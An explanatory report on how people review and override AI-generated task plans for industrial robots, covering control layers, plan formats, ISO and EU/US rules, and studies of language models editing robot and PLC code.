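# Human review and override of AI-generated task plans for industrial robots

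## Industrial robots, task plans and what changes when AI writes them

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, most often a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a factory. ISO, the international standards body, defines it as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". The industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), counted five million in operation in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed program that engineers wrote and tested before production began.

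Developers now use AI to write part of that program, usually the task plan. The task plan lists, in order, the steps a robot is to carry out, with objects, positions and conditions, but doesn't specify individual motor commands. The AI planner that writes or changes it is a learned model, usually a language model like those behind chatbots. It can turn a sentence such as "load the steel parts into machine 2" into a plan without any programming by the user. It can also produce a flawed plan, meaning one that would cause harm, damage or the wrong result if it ran. People guard against flawed plans by review and by override. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes human oversight as more complex and more necessary once AI gives robots more autonomy.

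### The robot cell and its layers of control

A robot cell consists of a robot, its tools and workpieces, the machines around it, and the safeguards that protect people. One common kind of cell loads machines. For example, a robot arm takes a blank (a raw metal part) from a tray, puts it in a milling machine's vise, and takes it out after cutting.

Such a cell is controlled in layers. The lowest layer, motor control, corrects the position or torque of each joint many times a second. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes arms that run this loop 1,000 times a second. Nobody reviews the corrections at that pace or needs to, because the loop works the same way whatever the job.

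The next level up is the motion path, the route the gripper takes through space. Software receives a target pose (a position and an orientation) and computes the joint angles that bring the gripper there. It must also keep the arm's elbow clear of the door frame.

The task plan is the next layer up. It specifies which blank to pick, which machine to load and what must be true before the arm goes in. A plan usually calls on skills, which are prepared and tested robot actions such as pick or place, and supplies their parameters (the arm, object and position).

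The production order is the top layer and sets which parts the factory makes, how many, on which line and by when. AI is now used at this layer too. In a press release of October 2026, Siemens described an AI agent at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, that generates several production scenarios when new orders arrive and shows human planners the effect of each. Before anyone puts the proposals into practice, they are checked in a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep in step with the real plant or cell.

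Another computer, the programmable logic controller (PLC), coordinates the robot with the machines around it. The PLC repeatedly reads the sensors, applies fixed rules and sets its outputs. For example, if the door sensor reads "open" and the vise is empty, the PLC lets the arm enter.

Safety functions run alongside all of these layers. A safety function is a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as the one that stops the arm when someone opens the gate in the fence. Together with fixed limits on speed, force or reach, these functions make up the fixed safety layer, which acts on the robot whatever the AI planner proposes. This layer does not stop the robot from putting the wrong alloy in the vise, because the robot can do so without exceeding a limit or triggering a safety function.

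### How engineers program a robot without AI

To program a robot online, an engineer stands at the cell and uses a handheld control unit called a teach pendant to move the arm to each position and store it. Offline, the engineer works on a computer, in a simulation of the cell. Both methods reduce the risk of problems at startup but require specialist knowledge of robot languages, coordinate frames, tools, sensors and the process itself, as *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out. Much of AI's appeal here is that it could reduce the need for this knowledge.

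The engineer then tests the program, typically running it slowly with an empty gripper, then with parts, then at full speed, and correcting whatever is a few millimetres off. Once the cell passes, the engineer freezes the program. The robot runs that version from then on, and any change requires a new round of tests.

Freezing works because the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and state produce the same action. The state is whatever the controller has stored, such as the fact that it has reached step 7 and the gripper is holding a part. A deterministic program can still have faults, but a fault that a test has triggered once will recur under the same conditions, so engineers can find and fix it.

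Language models commonly pick each next word partly at random, so the same request can produce different plans. A small change in wording can also change the plan. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, surveyed the limitations that developers report for industrial AI agents. Poor generalisation and limited real-world validation, counted as one group, ranked first. Hallucination and instability, a group that includes varying behaviour across repeated runs, tied for second with data problems. When such a model replaces fixed logic for a decision, earlier tests are therefore weaker evidence of what the next run will do. How much that matters depends on the decision.

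### Four forms of AI-made plan

An AI planner can express the job of loading a blank in several ways, which differ in how much of the plan a person can read.

The simplest form of task plan is a list of skills: pick blank 14 with arm A, wait until door 1 is open, place the blank in vise 1, close the vise, withdraw. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, gave a language model a short description of a laboratory production plant and of what each module could do, such as "Transport workpiece", and asked it to arrange the functions it needed into a process. The model was from the GPT-3 era, which suggests that writing this kind of plan doesn't require a very capable model. Skills can also contain other skills. In the system that Schroder and colleagues built, the single line "pick and place" expands into nine smaller actions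 (seven moves, a grasp and a release), and a reviewer can read just that line or expand it to check each action.

A behaviour tree adds branches by arranging conditions and actions in a tree, which the controller works through repeatedly from the top. For the milling machine, the tree might tell the robot to place the blank if the door is open, and otherwise to request that it be opened and wait. If the grasp fails, the robot might try once more, then call the operator. Anyone reading the tree has to follow all these branches, including some that may run only once a month. *Bridging Semantics and Physical Execution* (2026), a paper on robotic assembly, cites several systems that pair language models with behaviour trees, including LLM-BT and HBTP.

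Some planners write robot code instead. The code might put the loading steps inside a loop that ends when the tray is empty, and calculate the position of each blank from its row and column. An error in that calculation is much harder to spot than a wrong line in a list. The system in *IMR-LLM* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first produces a task plan for several robots that share machines, then writes Python code for each operation. In the functions that do the work, every statement calls a skill that engineers have already built. To polish a part, for instance, the code calls skills that photograph the part, find its edge, compute the tool's route, move to the start, polish, and return.

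The language model does only part of this planning. It sets the order of operations for each workpiece, and a conventional scheduling algorithm determines which robot uses a shared machine first. In tests on 50 simulated tasks, a run counted as a success only if it finished every operation on the best schedule. The method succeeded on 90% of single-robot tasks and 68% of complex tasks with up to seven robots. When Su and colleagues had the model write the whole order, success on the complex tasks fell to zero. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably score higher. Even so, an "AI-generated" plan may be sound because of the conventional scheduling algorithm.

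In the last form, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without a list, tree or code. Given a picture of the tray and the words "put the blank in the vise", it outputs a short movement, then uses a new image to output the next. *VLAMotor* (2026) distinguishes two designs. A monolithic model goes directly from image to movement, while a hierarchical one first breaks the task into a sequence of basic actions, which a second component converts into motor commands. A person could in principle inspect the hierarchical model's plan, though only down to the basic actions. General-purpose models are starting to be used for direct control too. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) takes GPT-6 as its starting point.

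### When the AI works, and when people step in

In design-time use, AI writes or edits a program that engineers test, freeze and then run unchanged. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation* describes a system in which a language model writes programs for RobotStudio, a robot simulation package. The system runs each program on a virtual controller and corrects it using event logs, joint readings and signals. The virtual run matters because generated code can match the request and still fail in the actual cell. Siemens says its Eigen Engineering Agent, a commercial product that carries out automation engineering tasks from end to end, is available to more than 600,000 users of its TIA Portal software, though this figure doesn't measure actual use. TMTPost's *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*, a Chinese article of October 2026, covers how general language models are changing robot development. In it,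 the founder of MicroFactory, an automation start-up, describes a customer project in which such models generated the control scheme and dedicated programs carried out the work.

Run-time use means AI writes or changes plans while the cell is in production. Engineers can test the planner beforehand, but not every plan it will write. Some plans will be new when production is under way, and the robot may be waiting for them.

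In review, a person examines a description of what the robot would do and approves, corrects or rejects it. The reviewer may have days and a simulation at design time, but perhaps only a minute at run time. In an override, a person stops, changes or replaces what the robot is doing. The arm is already moving by then, so some of the damage may already have happened. A monolithic vision-language-action model provides almost nothing to review before the movement starts, so safety depends more on override and the fixed safety layer.

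Several people share this work. The manufacturer builds the arm and its controller. The integrator combines the arm with grippers, machines and fences into a working cell, programs it and sets up its safeguards. The operator runs the cell during the shift, feeds it material and clears jams. The reviewer approves or rejects plans, and may be the operator, a process engineer or someone hired for the purpose. A remote supervisor watches several robots over a network and steps in when one gets stuck. *ROSA* (2026) describes a similar "robot factory", where fleets of robots do known tasks and people handle the exceptions. It cites Amazon's warehouses as an early version, in which operators can intervene when a robot fails to complete an action, meets uncertainty or reaches a safety-critical state. Law and standards assign duties to several of these roles, and a person with two roles can have the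 duties of both.

### How mature the field is

Most of the published evidence comes from laboratories. Henkel and colleagues screened 2,341 publications on industrial agents that rely on foundation models (large, broadly trained models, including language models) and kept 88 that reported a concrete application. They graded each on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for operational use. Sixty-six (75.0%) were at levels 4 to 6, which cover prototypes and early validation. Fourteen were at an earlier stage, and eight (9.1%) offered deployment-oriented evidence.

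The survey contains less evidence about robot cells than those shares suggest, because it also covers power grids, cloud computing and chip design. Only 19 of the 88 publications concern production and manufacturing control, and only three of those deal with robotic manipulation or with people and robots working together. Planning made up 6.5% of the purposes that Henkel and colleagues recorded, against 35.6% in an earlier review of conventional industrial agents and digital twins. They suspect that unreliable output is one reason for the lower share. Their search ended in September 2025, and they caution that companies often have reasons not to publish about working systems, so the share in factories could be quite different from the 9.1% found in the literature.

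Newer reports show AI-driven robots in real plants, with mixed results. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Siemens team adapted a vision-language-action model to one job in Erlangen. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close flat. The team recorded 2,535 demonstrations on site, about ten hours' worth, and retrained the model after each round. They had already dropped shaking the bag to settle its contents, a useful human technique, because the model has no memory and could not learn the repeated motion. They write that the success rates "did not meet expectations". In the final unconstrained trials, 65% of the failed attempts left some of the contents lying on top of the product.

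In BMW's humanoid pilot in South Carolina, the Figure 02 robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours over ten months in 2025, according to BMW's account in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). It worked behind additional safety barriers and partitions. That is real production volume, but a count of parts doesn't show how often the robot made errors or people intervened. In late November 2026, Siemens was still developing robots to unpack factory deliveries, according to *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, 2026). The IFR expects wide adoption of AI with traditional industrial robots to take another five to ten years.

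### An illustrative cell

Few factories publish how many AI-made plans they run or how many of those are flawed, so this example uses a hypothetical cell with simple numbers. Two robot arms, A and B, load two milling machines from a shared tray of blanks. The mix of parts changes through the day, so an AI planner writes a new plan for each loading job. In an eight-hour shift it writes 400 plans, and 8 of them are flawed.

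The cell is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A real cell might do far better or far worse. The planner produces 50 plans an hour, or one every 72 seconds on average. Two per cent of the plans are flawed, or about one an hour, and nobody knows beforehand which one. A flawed plan might send arm A into a machine whose door is still closing, which anyone nearby would notice at once. Or it might load a blank of the wrong alloy, and every later step would run smoothly until someone measured the finished part.

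## Establishing what standards and law require

The people who build a robot cell need to know which duties they already have before they design a review. Laws bind whoever sells or runs the machine. Standards are technical documents that companies mostly choose to follow, often because this is the easiest way to show that a machine meets the law. The European Union (EU) recognises some standards, called harmonised standards, for particular laws. If a product complies with one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

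Nearly all of these rules concern how a robot stops and what limits it must stay within. Very few concern whether a person understands or approves what the robot is about to do, so a robot cell can comply while running AI-generated plans that nobody has read. EU law contains two partial exceptions: a duty to communicate planned actions to operators, and a human-oversight requirement for high-risk AI. The oversight requirement may not cover an ordinary AI planner.

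### Robot safety standards

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, which is the manufacturer's responsibility. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers robot applications and cells, so it matters most to the integrator. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, Part 2 includes safeguarding methods and emphasises risk assessment, in which the integrator works out what could hurt someone and how to prevent it.

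Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that the new editions of ISO 10218 state functional-safety requirements that were previously implied. ANSI, the US standards body, also lists new requirements for operating modes and for cybersecurity where it affects safety, as well as a division of robots into two functional-safety classes.

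The contents list in ISO's final draft of *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2024) has headings for emergency, protective and normal stops, monitoring speed and standstill, limiting stopping time and distance, restarting after a stop, and mechanical and software limits on where the arm can go. No heading in the chapters on design and verification concerns checking a task plan before it runs. Headings don't show every clause beneath them, but a duty to review plans would be unlikely to appear only under "Modes" or "Controls".

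A robot's operating mode affects when a plan can run. In manual mode, an engineer typically moves the arm slowly while holding an enabling switch, and the arm stops when the engineer lets go. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program with the gate shut. An AI planner should act only in automatic mode. If it could also act in manual mode, an engineer could be standing beside the arm when it began a step that nobody in the cell had asked for.

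Another standard, ISO 13849, grades the reliability of the safety-related parts of a control system from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. The grade depends on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a failure that leaves the safety function unable to act when needed. Level d, the default for robots in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, means a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. The upper figure is equivalent to one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous running.

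The illustrative cell shows why human review can't replace such a function. Its planner writes one flawed plan an hour. Suppose that one flawed plan in a hundred could injure someone, and that the reviewer catches 99% of those. Dangerous plans then get past the reviewer at a rate of 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ an hour, or one every 10,000 hours, which is about five years of single-shift work. This rate is 100 times the maximum for level d. The comparison is rough because a missed plan and a failed safety function are different events, but 99% is a generous guess for a person who has about a minute per plan. The integrator therefore has to prevent injuries with fences, interlocks and speed limits, and can use review for errors these don't prevent, such as the wrong alloy.

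### AI inside a safety function

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and using AI to design safety functions. A cell with an AI planner normally relies on conventional safety functions, so its fixed safety layer contains no AI.

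TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information and doesn't set requirements, so it can't forbid AI inside a safety function. It classifies AI technology by whether developers could show that it complies with existing functional safety standards. It also distinguishes levels of use by their final impact on the system, and compares the risk of different combinations of class and level. For AI whose compliance developers can't show directly, it describes a longer route with its own acceptance criteria.

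*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards published as an identical national edition, cautions in its introduction that developers find it difficult to explain why a machine-learned function behaves as it does, or to guarantee its performance. A model that keeps learning also drifts away from the behaviour that engineers tested. One remedy in the report is a supervision function, which constrains the system to safe limits.

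ISO and IEC are writing requirements on the subject in a series of technical specifications called TS 22440. Part 1 covers the same three uses, and developers are meant to apply it together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is complete, anyone who wants to put AI inside a safety function has guidance but no finished set of AI-specific requirements.

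### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires of control systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It governs how manufacturers design and build machinery, and lets member states add rules that protect workers during use. Machines that work together as a whole count as one machine, so the illustrative cell, including its milling machines, would be a single product. An integrator that sells the cell under its own name is its manufacturer, as is a factory that builds a cell for its own use.

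The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment. If the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, the assessment must cover any resulting hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. A designer can work out the worst harm any plan could do with the available skills and within the fixed limits, even without being able to list every plan in advance. Until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers should base the assessment on current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), and also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

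Point 1.2.1 of Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets out the requirements for control systems. Hardware faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An AI planner that could raise a safe speed limit to finish an order sooner would break this rule. The control system must also be able to log data about interventions and uploaded versions of safety software for five years after the upload.

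Further requirements apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs safety functions, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it inherently safe.

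The limit on task and movement space applies most directly to plans. Movement space is easier to restrict than the task, because a fixed limit can keep arm A out of a region whatever the plan contains. If the manufacturer defines the task as "load blanks from the tray into machines 1 and 2", a plan that loads the wrong alloy still fits the definition. A definition that lists which blank may go into which machine for each order would exclude that plan, but someone or something would then have to compare every plan with the list. The Regulation doesn't specify how narrow the definition must be.

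The requirement that people be able to correct the machine resembles a right to override it, but its stated purpose is safety. The manufacturer doesn't have to let an operator change a plan that is wasteful but safe.

Whether these requirements apply to a particular AI planner depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Regulation doesn't define. A language model that its supplier has frozen doesn't learn from one order to the next, but it keeps producing plans that no engineer has tested. The term could be read narrowly to cover only models that change themselves, or broadly to cover any cell whose behaviour changes with its plans. A manufacturer that doesn't want to rely on the narrow reading will have to meet all three requirements.

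Where self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must assess that system because the manufacturer can't certify it alone. Four industry associations, representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment, objected in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they considered the provision's meaning unsettled and wanted at least 24 more months. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, opposed the delay. When the associations revised their paper in early 2026, they dropped the request about AI without giving a reason.

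### Starting, showing and supervising a plan

The Machinery Regulation does not require a person to approve a plan before it runs. Under point 1.2.3, someone must normally start a machine deliberately, and do so again after a stop or a significant change in operating conditions. In automatic mode, however, the machine may start, restart or change its operating conditions without human intervention, provided that this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Under this exception, the illustrative cell could run all 400 plans in a shift.

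Point 1.2.5 is much stricter about work inside the safeguards. If a machine has to run with its guard open or a protective device switched off, the selected mode must disable all other modes and allow hazardous movements only while a person holds a control. It must also keep the risk low, prevent hazards from linked sequences, and ensure that nobody can trigger a hazardous movement by acting on a sensor. A manufacturer that can't meet all these conditions must make the work area safe by other means. Since a task plan is a linked sequence, a whole AI-written plan should not run in that mode while an engineer is working beside the arm.

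The requirement closest to plan review is in point 1.1.6, among the ergonomic principles. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt a self-evolving machine to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, such as "what it is going to do and why". A manufacturer could meet this requirement by displaying the next steps on a screen as the arm begins them, which would give the operator no opportunity to refuse the plan and perhaps no time to read it.

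The same principles include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Point 1.7.1.1 also requires that the information for controlling a machine not overload the operator. These principles are not absolute prohibitions, but manufacturers must take them into account. Approving a plan every 72 seconds for eight hours is hard to reconcile with any of them. Requiring a person to approve every plan could therefore make it harder to comply.

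Point 1.2.4.3 allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards. A manufacturer can't leave a known hazard in the cell and rely on an operator to press the button in time. The emergency stop must work in every mode. It must also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, which could include a milling machine in the illustrative cell.

The Regulation sets unusually precise rules for remote supervisors, but only for autonomous mobile machinery, such as an arm mounted on a self-driving cart. Point 3.2.4 limits the supervisor's controls to starting the machine, stopping it, or moving it to a safe position and state. These controls must work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while the protective devices are operational. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations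 that need intervention, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

These controls would not let the supervisor choose a different blank or reorder a plan. Someone who guides the machine by remote control is a driver, and different requirements apply. The restriction is sensible where a person sees the scene only through a camera, but it also means that a supervisor can use these controls to stop a flawed plan, not to repair it.

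Arms A and B are bolted to the floor, so point 3.2.4 doesn't cover them. The Regulation has no similar list of permitted actions for remote supervisors of fixed cells, but its general rules on starting still apply. The person at each control position must be able to make sure that the danger zone is empty before a start, or the control system must prevent the start while someone is inside. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to get out or prevent the start.

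### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer than the Machinery Regulation to requiring that people can judge a plan. Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An AI planner's output is a plan, so Article 14 would call for the means to review and override a high-risk planner's plans, but it would not require someone to approve each one.

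Machinery manufacturers will not apply Article 14 directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a section of the AI Act's annex that lists products exempt from most of the high-risk rules. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the EU's legislators.

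The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. In the meantime, the amended text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* allows manufacturers to rely on harmonised standards developed under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements will still apply in full from January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

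All of this concerns high-risk AI, and an AI planner may not qualify. An AI system built into a machine is generally high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs assessment by an outside body. Regulation 2026/1744 excludes from the definition of a safety component AI that serves solely the non-safety aspects of automation, performance optimisation, user assistance, convenience and similar purposes. However, AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. A planner that puts loading steps in order looks like automation, but whether its failure would endanger anyone depends on the rest of the robot cell.

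Suppose a fence surrounds the illustrative cell and a conventional safety function stops both arms when someone opens the gate. The worst plan might then break a tool, but it could not put an arm within reach of a person. The manufacturer therefore has a good argument that the planner is not a safety component. That argument could still fail, because the new definition also covers components whose failure endangers property, and the Regulation doesn't say how serious the damage must be.

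In a cell without a fence, the planner might judge from camera images whether someone is near and how fast the arms may move. A wrong judgement could injure someone, so the planner is a safety component. If it also counts as self-evolving, it needs outside assessment and would be high-risk under the AI Act. Careful integrators will avoid this design, so the Act's oversight requirement is more likely to apply to a design they won't use than to an ordinary planner whose plans people might review.

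One duty in the AI Act does extend to ordinary planners. Article 4, as amended by Regulation 2026/1744, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate them, but the companies don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The dispute over the machinery exemption

Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani (2026), two leaders of the ETUC, object on worker-safety grounds to moving machinery out of the AI Act. Writing in the online magazine Social Europe, they imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the move leaves such systems without equivalent AI-specific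 rules until as late as August 2028, and that standards may guide manufacturers in the meantime but can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" would let critical systems escape the high-risk rules.

IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, predicted "dangerous loopholes" and asked for evidence that the original arrangement was a disproportionate burden on manufacturers.

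Manufacturers argue that a company putting AI into a machine would have had to show compliance with two overlapping laws. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the trade association for digital industries, puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year, based on a 2025 study published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. That figure is a maximum, and it comes from an association that wanted the change. Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. They have a point, because the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 lists provisions that let manufacturers include AI checks in their existing risk and quality management.

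Workers lose less than the objection suggests, at least on paper. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products were not due to apply until August 2027, and the same Regulation postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products that remain under the Act. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its version of the rules by that date. The forklift's brake would also still be a safety component under the new definition, because its failure would endanger people.

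The unions have a stronger case about the content of the future rules, because a delegated act could be late or weaker than the original. Their example also exposes a gap in the Machinery Regulation, which gives drivers and workers' safety representatives no right to see the recorded data on safety-related decisions. The regulation requires this recording only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks.

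The dispute changes little for an AI planner that stays outside the safety functions, because such a planner would probably not have been high-risk under the old arrangement either.

### The position in the United States

US federal law puts the main duties on the employer that runs the robot cell. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, has no standard specific to robots. Its general rules require employers to guard dangerous machine parts and to cut off and lock out a machine's energy before maintenance. Under the general duty clause, employers must also keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. None of these duties requires anyone to review a task plan.

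ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the US edition of ISO 10218, has the same emphasis on stops, limits and safeguards as the international text. It is voluntary, but OSHA can cite an industry standard as evidence that employers recognise a hazard and know how to reduce it. Companies that sell robot cells in both the US and the EU will usually find the EU's requirements more demanding.

| Rule | What it requires of human oversight | Date |
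|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Means to stop the robot, select its mode and enable movement; no heading in Part 1's design chapters on plan review | February 2025 (voluntary) |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | As ISO 10218 | 2025 (voluntary) |
| ISO 13849 | Nothing directly; grades the reliability of safety functions | In use (voluntary) |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing binding; guidance on AI and safety functions | January 2024 |
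| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI and safety functions, in preparation | Part 3 in committee draft, April 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, point 1.1.6 | Communicate planned actions to operators where relevant; avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, point 1.2.1 | Keep self-evolving machines within their task and space; make safety corrections possible at all times | 20 January 2027 |
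| Machinery Regulation, point 1.2.4.3 | Provide emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, point 3.2.4 | Let remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machinery only start it, stop it or move it to safety | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support the AI literacy of staff | February 2025, amended July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14, through delegated acts | Enable people to understand, disregard and interrupt high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 |
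| OSHA duties | No plan review; guard machines, lock out energy, control recognised hazards | In force |

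## Deciding which control logic AI may replace

Standards and law largely let integrators choose which decisions in a robot cell to give to AI, as long as the safety functions work. An AI-written program that engineers test and freeze before use is almost as easy to oversee as fixed logic. Oversight is harder when AI makes decisions during production, and the integrator then has to keep enough fixed logic beneath the AI to prevent injuries and collisions.

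### What reviewers gain from fixed logic

Because a fixed program is deterministic, a test result remains valid for later runs. Engineers can also test every state that matters if there are few enough. In the illustrative cell, each of the two doors is open or closed, each vise and each gripper is full or empty, and each arm is outside the machines, in machine 1 or in machine 2. That makes 2⁶ × 3² = 576 combinations, which a script can work through in simulation. By contrast, an AI planner that chooses each of five steps from 20 combinations of skill and parameters has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible plans.

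Fixed logic also includes interlocks, rules that block an action until a condition holds. One example is the PLC rule that keeps an arm out of a machine until the door is open. A reviewer who knows this interlock works doesn't have to check every plan for steps that move the arm in while the door is closed.

When something goes wrong with conventional control logic, an engineer can trace the cause to the line of code that issued the command and the sensor reading that triggered it. A language model can generate an explanation for its decision, but that text may not describe what produced the decision.

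How much of this AI removes depends on where the integrator uses it:

| Use of AI | Repeatable behaviour | Testing of every state | Interlocks | Traceable causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI edits a program that engineers test and freeze | Kept | Kept | Kept, if engineers check any that AI edits | Kept, though nobody may know the reason for a line |
| AI planner arranges tested skills during production | Kept for each skill, lost for plans | Kept for each skill, lost for plans | Kept | Partly lost |
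| AI sends commands to machines during production | Lost | Lost | Kept only where the PLC still enforces them | Partly lost |
| AI interprets sensor data for a safety function | Weakened, because camera images never repeat exactly | Lost | Weakened, because they depend on an AI estimate | Largely lost |

### AI that edits programs before production

Language models get little training on RAPID, the robot maker ABB's own programming language, because companies publish little RAPID code. Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, tested whether a general-purpose model could still edit RAPID programs from AKE Technologies, a company that builds production systems. They chose Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that a small company can run on its own server without sending confidential code elsewhere. They gave it AKE's coding rules and a few worked examples, then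 tested it on 1,720 real movement routines.

The model made each edit ten times, and a rule-based checker examined every version. Fares and Herbold's accuracy figure counts an edit as a success if at least one of the ten versions was correct. The share of edits with ten correct versions was much lower. These are the results for prompts in English:

| Edit | At least one of ten versions correct | All ten correct |
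|---|---|---|
| Change an argument, such as the speed | 99.4% | 74.1% |
| Add an offset movement | 92.0% | 39.9% |
| Reverse a routine | 83.7% | 52.9% |

The chance that a single version is correct lies between the two columns. A company with such a checker can keep generating versions until one passes, but a company without one has to find the errors by reading each version. Some errors would be easy to miss. The model sometimes changed an argument nobody had asked it to change, or mishandled the intermediate movement that AKE requires when an arm leaves its home position.

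Fares and Herbold conclude that full automation may be possible for the simplest edits, and that developers must check the rest. Their checker compares code with rules without running the robot, so code that passes still needs the usual tests in the cell. They point out that a conventional program could make the same edits more reliably, though writing it would take more expertise. AKE's developers doubted that automating such small changes would save much time.

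Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, built a conversational assistant for PLC programming with four levels of access. At the first level, it gives advice, and at the second, it shows code on request. At the third, the engineer triggers compilation, which translates the code into a form the PLC can run and reports any errors. At the fourth, the engineer explicitly approves sending the code to the PLC.

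The assistant uses data about the particular plant, including its inputs and outputs, device labels and existing programs. In the demonstration, on a machine that sorts metal discs by colour, Kersting and Benndorf also had to explain the physical layout, such as where the disc magazines were and which way the conveyor ran. They haven't yet published success rates. Their four levels put the engineer's approval in the right places, but don't include a simulated run between compilation and deployment. Code can compile and run on the PLC but still send discs to the wrong boxes.

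That omission could matter a great deal. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written PLC programs in a simulated plant, where each command moved devices and workpieces and the resulting sensor readings went back to the program. Varying the conditions of 100 tasks produced 473 test cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both the easy and the medium cases, but in only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Two arms that share a tray and two machines pose this kind of problem. On the hard tasks that involved moving workpieces, 32% of the runs broke a safety rule.

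Kim and colleagues checked each program's format and its use of inputs and outputs before simulating it. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed these checks, 37% still failed the task or broke a safety rule. In their example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow but still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece.

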